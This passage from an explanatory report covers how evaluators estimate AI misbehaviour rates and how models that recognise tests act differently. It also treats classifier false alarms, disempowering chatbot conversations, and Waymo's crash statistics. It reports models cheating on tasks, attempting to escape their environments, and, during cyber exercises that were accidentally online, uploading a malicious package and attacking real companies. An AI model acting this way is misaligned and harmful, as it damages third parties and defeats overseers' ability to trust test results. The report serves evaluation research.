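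The calculation also requires the share of tests a model recognises, which nobody can measure directly. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that this gives only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also ask the model afterwards, but as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) argues, its answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test while it was working.

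Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. They gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores can't replace the 80% in the calculation, because they measure how well a model ranks transcripts when prompted, and a model at work may not judge whether it is being tested.

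All the models judged real sessions written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The model that wrote a session accounted for 11% of the variance in the ratings. Comparing one model's tests with another model's real sessions therefore partly measures writing style.

### Recognition can change behaviour in either direction

Models often misbehave even in tests they recognise. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six models respect warnings. The study compared a safety test with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real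 use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But an evaluator who assumed that recognising a test improves behaviour would have corrected these results in the wrong direction.

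An evaluator can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Because only the added line differed, this is better evidence that recognition affects cheating than a comparison between runs in which the model happened to recognise the test and runs in which it did not. However, the results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

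Other evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that its output mentioned being tested less often. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which such mentions had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. The effect evidently depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be about, so a correction that works for one model can't safely be applied to another.

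Evaluators have sometimes concluded that test results aren't worth interpreting. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's blackmail, murder and framing tests because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model for the same reason. According to Transformer, Apollo Research said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

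More realistic tests can help. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's past use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools. A judge model asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still said it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from several models.

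OpenAI's monitor found serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's endings and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. The fall was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model voiced awareness, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still could. The monitor found no cases at its highest severity level. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such cases could still be up to 55 in a million tasks, if the monitor catches every one and the simulation is faithful. Even then, the limit applies to use by OpenAI's staff, whose work differs from most customers'.

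### Four exercises connected to the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models treated the real world as a test. Evaluators usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

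Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped after identifying the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

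These cases prove that the models could carry out such attacks on real systems and that, in these conditions, they did. This finding doesn't depend on how realistic a simulation was. But seven runs can't show why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

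Anthropic's evidence came from an experiment in which it restarted each model partway through the incident transcript, changed what the model could see, and checked whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its actions. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. Summerfield and colleagues ask for controls of this kind.

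Tests before release had given no warning of the incidents. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of a similar exercise, with no permitted solution and a realistic internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. The earlier tests couldn't reveal this difference because they had never included an exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

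Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards apply. This is plausible, since all seven runs were attack exercises without the usual safeguards. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But these transcripts came from its own testing and training, not from customers, and we can't use the 3/n rule to get an upper limit on how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use without knowing how many of the runs gave a model both a real connection and a reason to misuse it.

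Some of Anthropic's other results suggest that the problem isn't confined to cyberattacks. In simulated programming tasks that a model couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 never did. But Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs of the simulated attack exercise, always after writing that its surroundings were fake. That was true, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if it wrote the same thing about a real system.

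The 33% rate is also hard to apply to real use because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, and because Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise. Suppose the rate is 33% whenever those conditions arise. If they arise in one session in 10,000, the model would cause severe harm in 33 sessions per million. If they arise in one session in 10 million, it would do so in 33 sessions per billion. More runs of the exercise would make the 33% more precise, but they couldn't show how often the conditions arise.

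## What records of AI systems in use can show

Evaluators need records of real use, rather than tests, to find out how often dangerous conditions arise in practice. To calculate a rate from these records, they need to know how many cases occurred and on how many occasions a case could have occurred. Public records of AI in use often contain only the number of cases.

A count of crashes can be misleading without the distance driven. Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities, and Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted their crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. The count nearly tripled, from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the cars drove more than four times as far in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. Counts can also mislead in comparisons between companies. *Risk Assessment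 of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the reports on driver-assistance systems more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

The rates being compared also have to count the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in a year when vehicles drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look much worse than it is.

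### What each kind of record contains

| Record | Cases that enter | Problems it can reveal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Conversations that one company keeps and analyses | Those recognisable from the text | Other companies' users, and what people do after the conversation |
| Incident databases | Events that someone reports, by choice or by law | Those that meet the reporting rule | Events nobody noticed or reported, and usually the amount of use |
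| User reports | Conversations that users rate or complain about | Mostly those that users recognise | Harm that users don't notice, or that they like |
| Company disclosures | Figures that a company decides to publish | Those that fit the company's definitions | Unpublished results, and often the sample and error rates |
| Press coverage | Cases that reach a journalist and seem newsworthy | Striking individual events | Ordinary cases, and all the uses in which nothing went wrong |

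Even when companies must report incidents, counting them takes a lot of work. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates, partly because two companies sometimes had to report the same crash. Removing these left 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. The researchers judged 159 of the remaining 736 serious enough that someone might have called the police.

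Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars and 41 involved driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023. Only Waymo published enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate a crash rate.

Without mileage, one can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for all the companies that report to NHTSA. But a difference in shares is easy to misread as a difference in crash rates. Crashes in which one car hits the side of another made up 29% of Cruise's serious crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had more of these crashes per mile, or fewer crashes of other kinds.

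### When most alarms are false

Conversation logs come closest to supplying both numbers, because a company knows how many conversations it has. But nobody can read millions of them, so companies use a classifier, usually another language model, to flag the ones that contain a given behaviour.

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) contain a behaviour. A classifier that catches 90% of cases flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, that adds 9,990 false alarms. The classifier then flags about 1.1% of all conversations, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of its flags are right.

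Medical screening has the same problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. The share flagged is a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

Share flagged = true rate × share of cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

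True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of cases caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), which recovers the true 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. The table shows the estimates an analyst would get from the same flags under different assumptions about the classifier.

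| Share of cases she thinks it catches | False-alarm rate she assumes | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 1.05% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 1.10% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero, while a ten-point error in the share of cases caught barely changes it. If the estimate is negative, the analyst at least knows that her assumptions don't fit the data. She would have to check about 38,000 conversations that don't contain the behaviour to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence.

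*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives among the 32, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative. Edwards and colleagues add that the test must have the same error rates in the main study as in the group used to check it. A classifier checked on English conversations, for example, may raise more false alarms in other languages.

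Checking flagged conversations often takes less work. If the analyst reads 1,000 randomly chosen flags and finds that 8.3% are correct, she can estimate that the classifier has found real cases in 0.09% of all conversations, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. This is a lower limit on the true rate because it leaves out the cases that the classifier missed, which are hard to find because only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations contains one.

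### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgment, or leading them to hand over personal decisions. The study used Clio, a tool that uses language models to classify and summarise conversations so that researchers can study them without reading the originals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool with a study of a million conversations.

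The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 on scales from "none" to "severe". It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. It found signs in 0.048% of all conversations that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one.

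The 95% interval around the second figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. On a separate sample of 5,000, the screener missed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers don't give the most important number, the false-alarm rate for severe ratings. If Opus wrongly rated only 0.7% of the screened conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 severe cases, or two thirds, would be false. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out an error rate that low, even if it finds no errors.

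Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could outweigh them. The study is better evidence of where the problem is concentrated. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. False alarms could explain this gap only if they were much more common in personal conversations. That is possible, since such conversations contain more to misread, but the gap is large.

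The overall rates describe one week of consumer use of Claude. About 40% of that use was software development, so a chatbot used less for programming would have a higher overall rate even if it behaved identically. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that the chatbot's users and behaviour resemble Claude's, but the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

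### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a different population, the people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

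With 800 million weekly users, the number Sharma and colleagues cite, 0.07% is 560,000 people. One column gives the share of users and the other the share of messages, and in the second row they also use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The share of users over a year could be much higher than the weekly share. It would still be 0.15% if the same users showed explicit signs every week, but about 7.8% if they were different people each week.

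OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly. It doesn't give the sample size or the classifier's error rates. Even a very low error rate per message can be too high for counting users. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, it would wrongly count about 0.1% of the users who send 100 messages a week, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimate of 0.07%. OpenAI does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether users were in distress.

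These figures can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, since people who don't use it can have the same symptoms. OpenAI's test results also can't show how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use, because the company built the tests around cases that its models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

### Why the number of reports rises

The number of incidents that people report is the product of three things:

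Reports = number of uses × cases per use × share of cases reported

If a company receives 100 reports of problems with its product one year and 600 the next, the product may have become six times as dangerous, or people may have used it three times as much and become twice as likely to report a problem. The number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Usage figures give the first factor. To measure the second, the company can draw a random sample of conversations each month and apply the same definitions and classifier to all of them. This gives a rate that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. The company can then estimate the third factor by checking how many of the cases in its sample led to a report. Even a real rise in cases per use doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because users may have started asking for riskier things. To find out, the company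 can give the old and new models the same past conversations and compare their responses.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether the potential for disempowerment in conversations with Claude had changed over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings.

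The share of disempowering conversations could also rise because the model got better at other tasks. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If the model improves and the complaints fall by half, 30 of the remaining 750 conversations are disempowering, so the share rises from 3% to 4% even though the number hasn't changed. Meng's formula implies that a sample of 500,000 doesn't protect against this kind of selection.

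Complaints alone would have been an even worse guide, because users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs up more often than average, even when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Their ratings were below average only when they had acted against their own values or judgment, which they often said they regretted.

A change in reporting rules can reduce the number of reported crashes even if driving does not improve. NHTSA at first required companies to report any physical contact. According to Waymo (2025), new requirements with thresholds closer to those for police reports took effect after 16 June 2025. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the 736 earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new rule excluded all of those, the count would fall by 78%.

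Press coverage filters cases further, because someone must report a case to a journalist and it must then seem worth publishing. Coverage of one case can prompt other people to come forward with older ones, so a cluster of articles may describe events spread over years. To look for a trend, a reader needs the date of each event, the amount of use at the time, and a list of cases compiled independently of the press. She can use the list to check whether the share of cases that reached the press has changed.

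An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, and these two crashes were enough to end both companies' programmes. Teoh and colleagues point out that such events may not be representative. For the most serious events, though, a lack of press coverage can be evidence that none occurred. They found no fatal crashes in the federal data for 2021 to 2024, and assumed that companies had not left any out because a death would have attracted so much attention. The same argument doesn't work for a scraped bumper or a private conversation with a chatbot, which could easily go unreported.

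### Waymo's miles and the human comparison

Waymo's safety record is easier to interpret because its injury crashes and mileage are both public. Companies must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

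Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates for the areas where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so they divided the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

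The result doesn't depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag opened, and its rate of those is also 82% lower.

Teoh and colleagues, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes, leaving the human figures unchanged and removing Waymo's minor crashes. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 372 crashes of any kind, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so without adjustment Waymo's rate was 83% higher. The researchers then read the crash descriptions and kept only the 64 that someone might have reported to police, which brought Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. These judgments are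 subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (95% interval 68% to 89%).

The two studies report almost identical reductions in injury crashes from very different underlying rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, less than half the 3.77 in Waymo's study. For San Francisco, the human rates are 1.27 and 6.71. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting by location, since Teoh and colleagues used averages for whole urban areas. They also found a lower injury crash rate for Waymo, 0.28 per million miles compared with 0.67 in Waymo's study. Combining the figures less favourable to Waymo, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.49 for people, still gives a reduction of 55%. This is only a rough check because the years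 and cities differ, but it suggests that a different benchmark would change the size of Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

Both studies rely on the mileage that Waymo publishes, but the company would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to account for the entire 82% reduction.

Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, because nobody was in the Waymo in nearly half of the 64 crashes. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by a similar amount, which suggests that empty cars are not the main reason. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If the benchmark were simply too high for every kind of crash, these reductions would be about the same.

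The comparison covers ordinary streets in five areas with little snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles, and doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, so the result shows that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers overall, but not whether it crashes less often than sober, attentive ones. The mileage is also too low to establish how Waymo affects deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes, and a fall from six to three could easily be chance.
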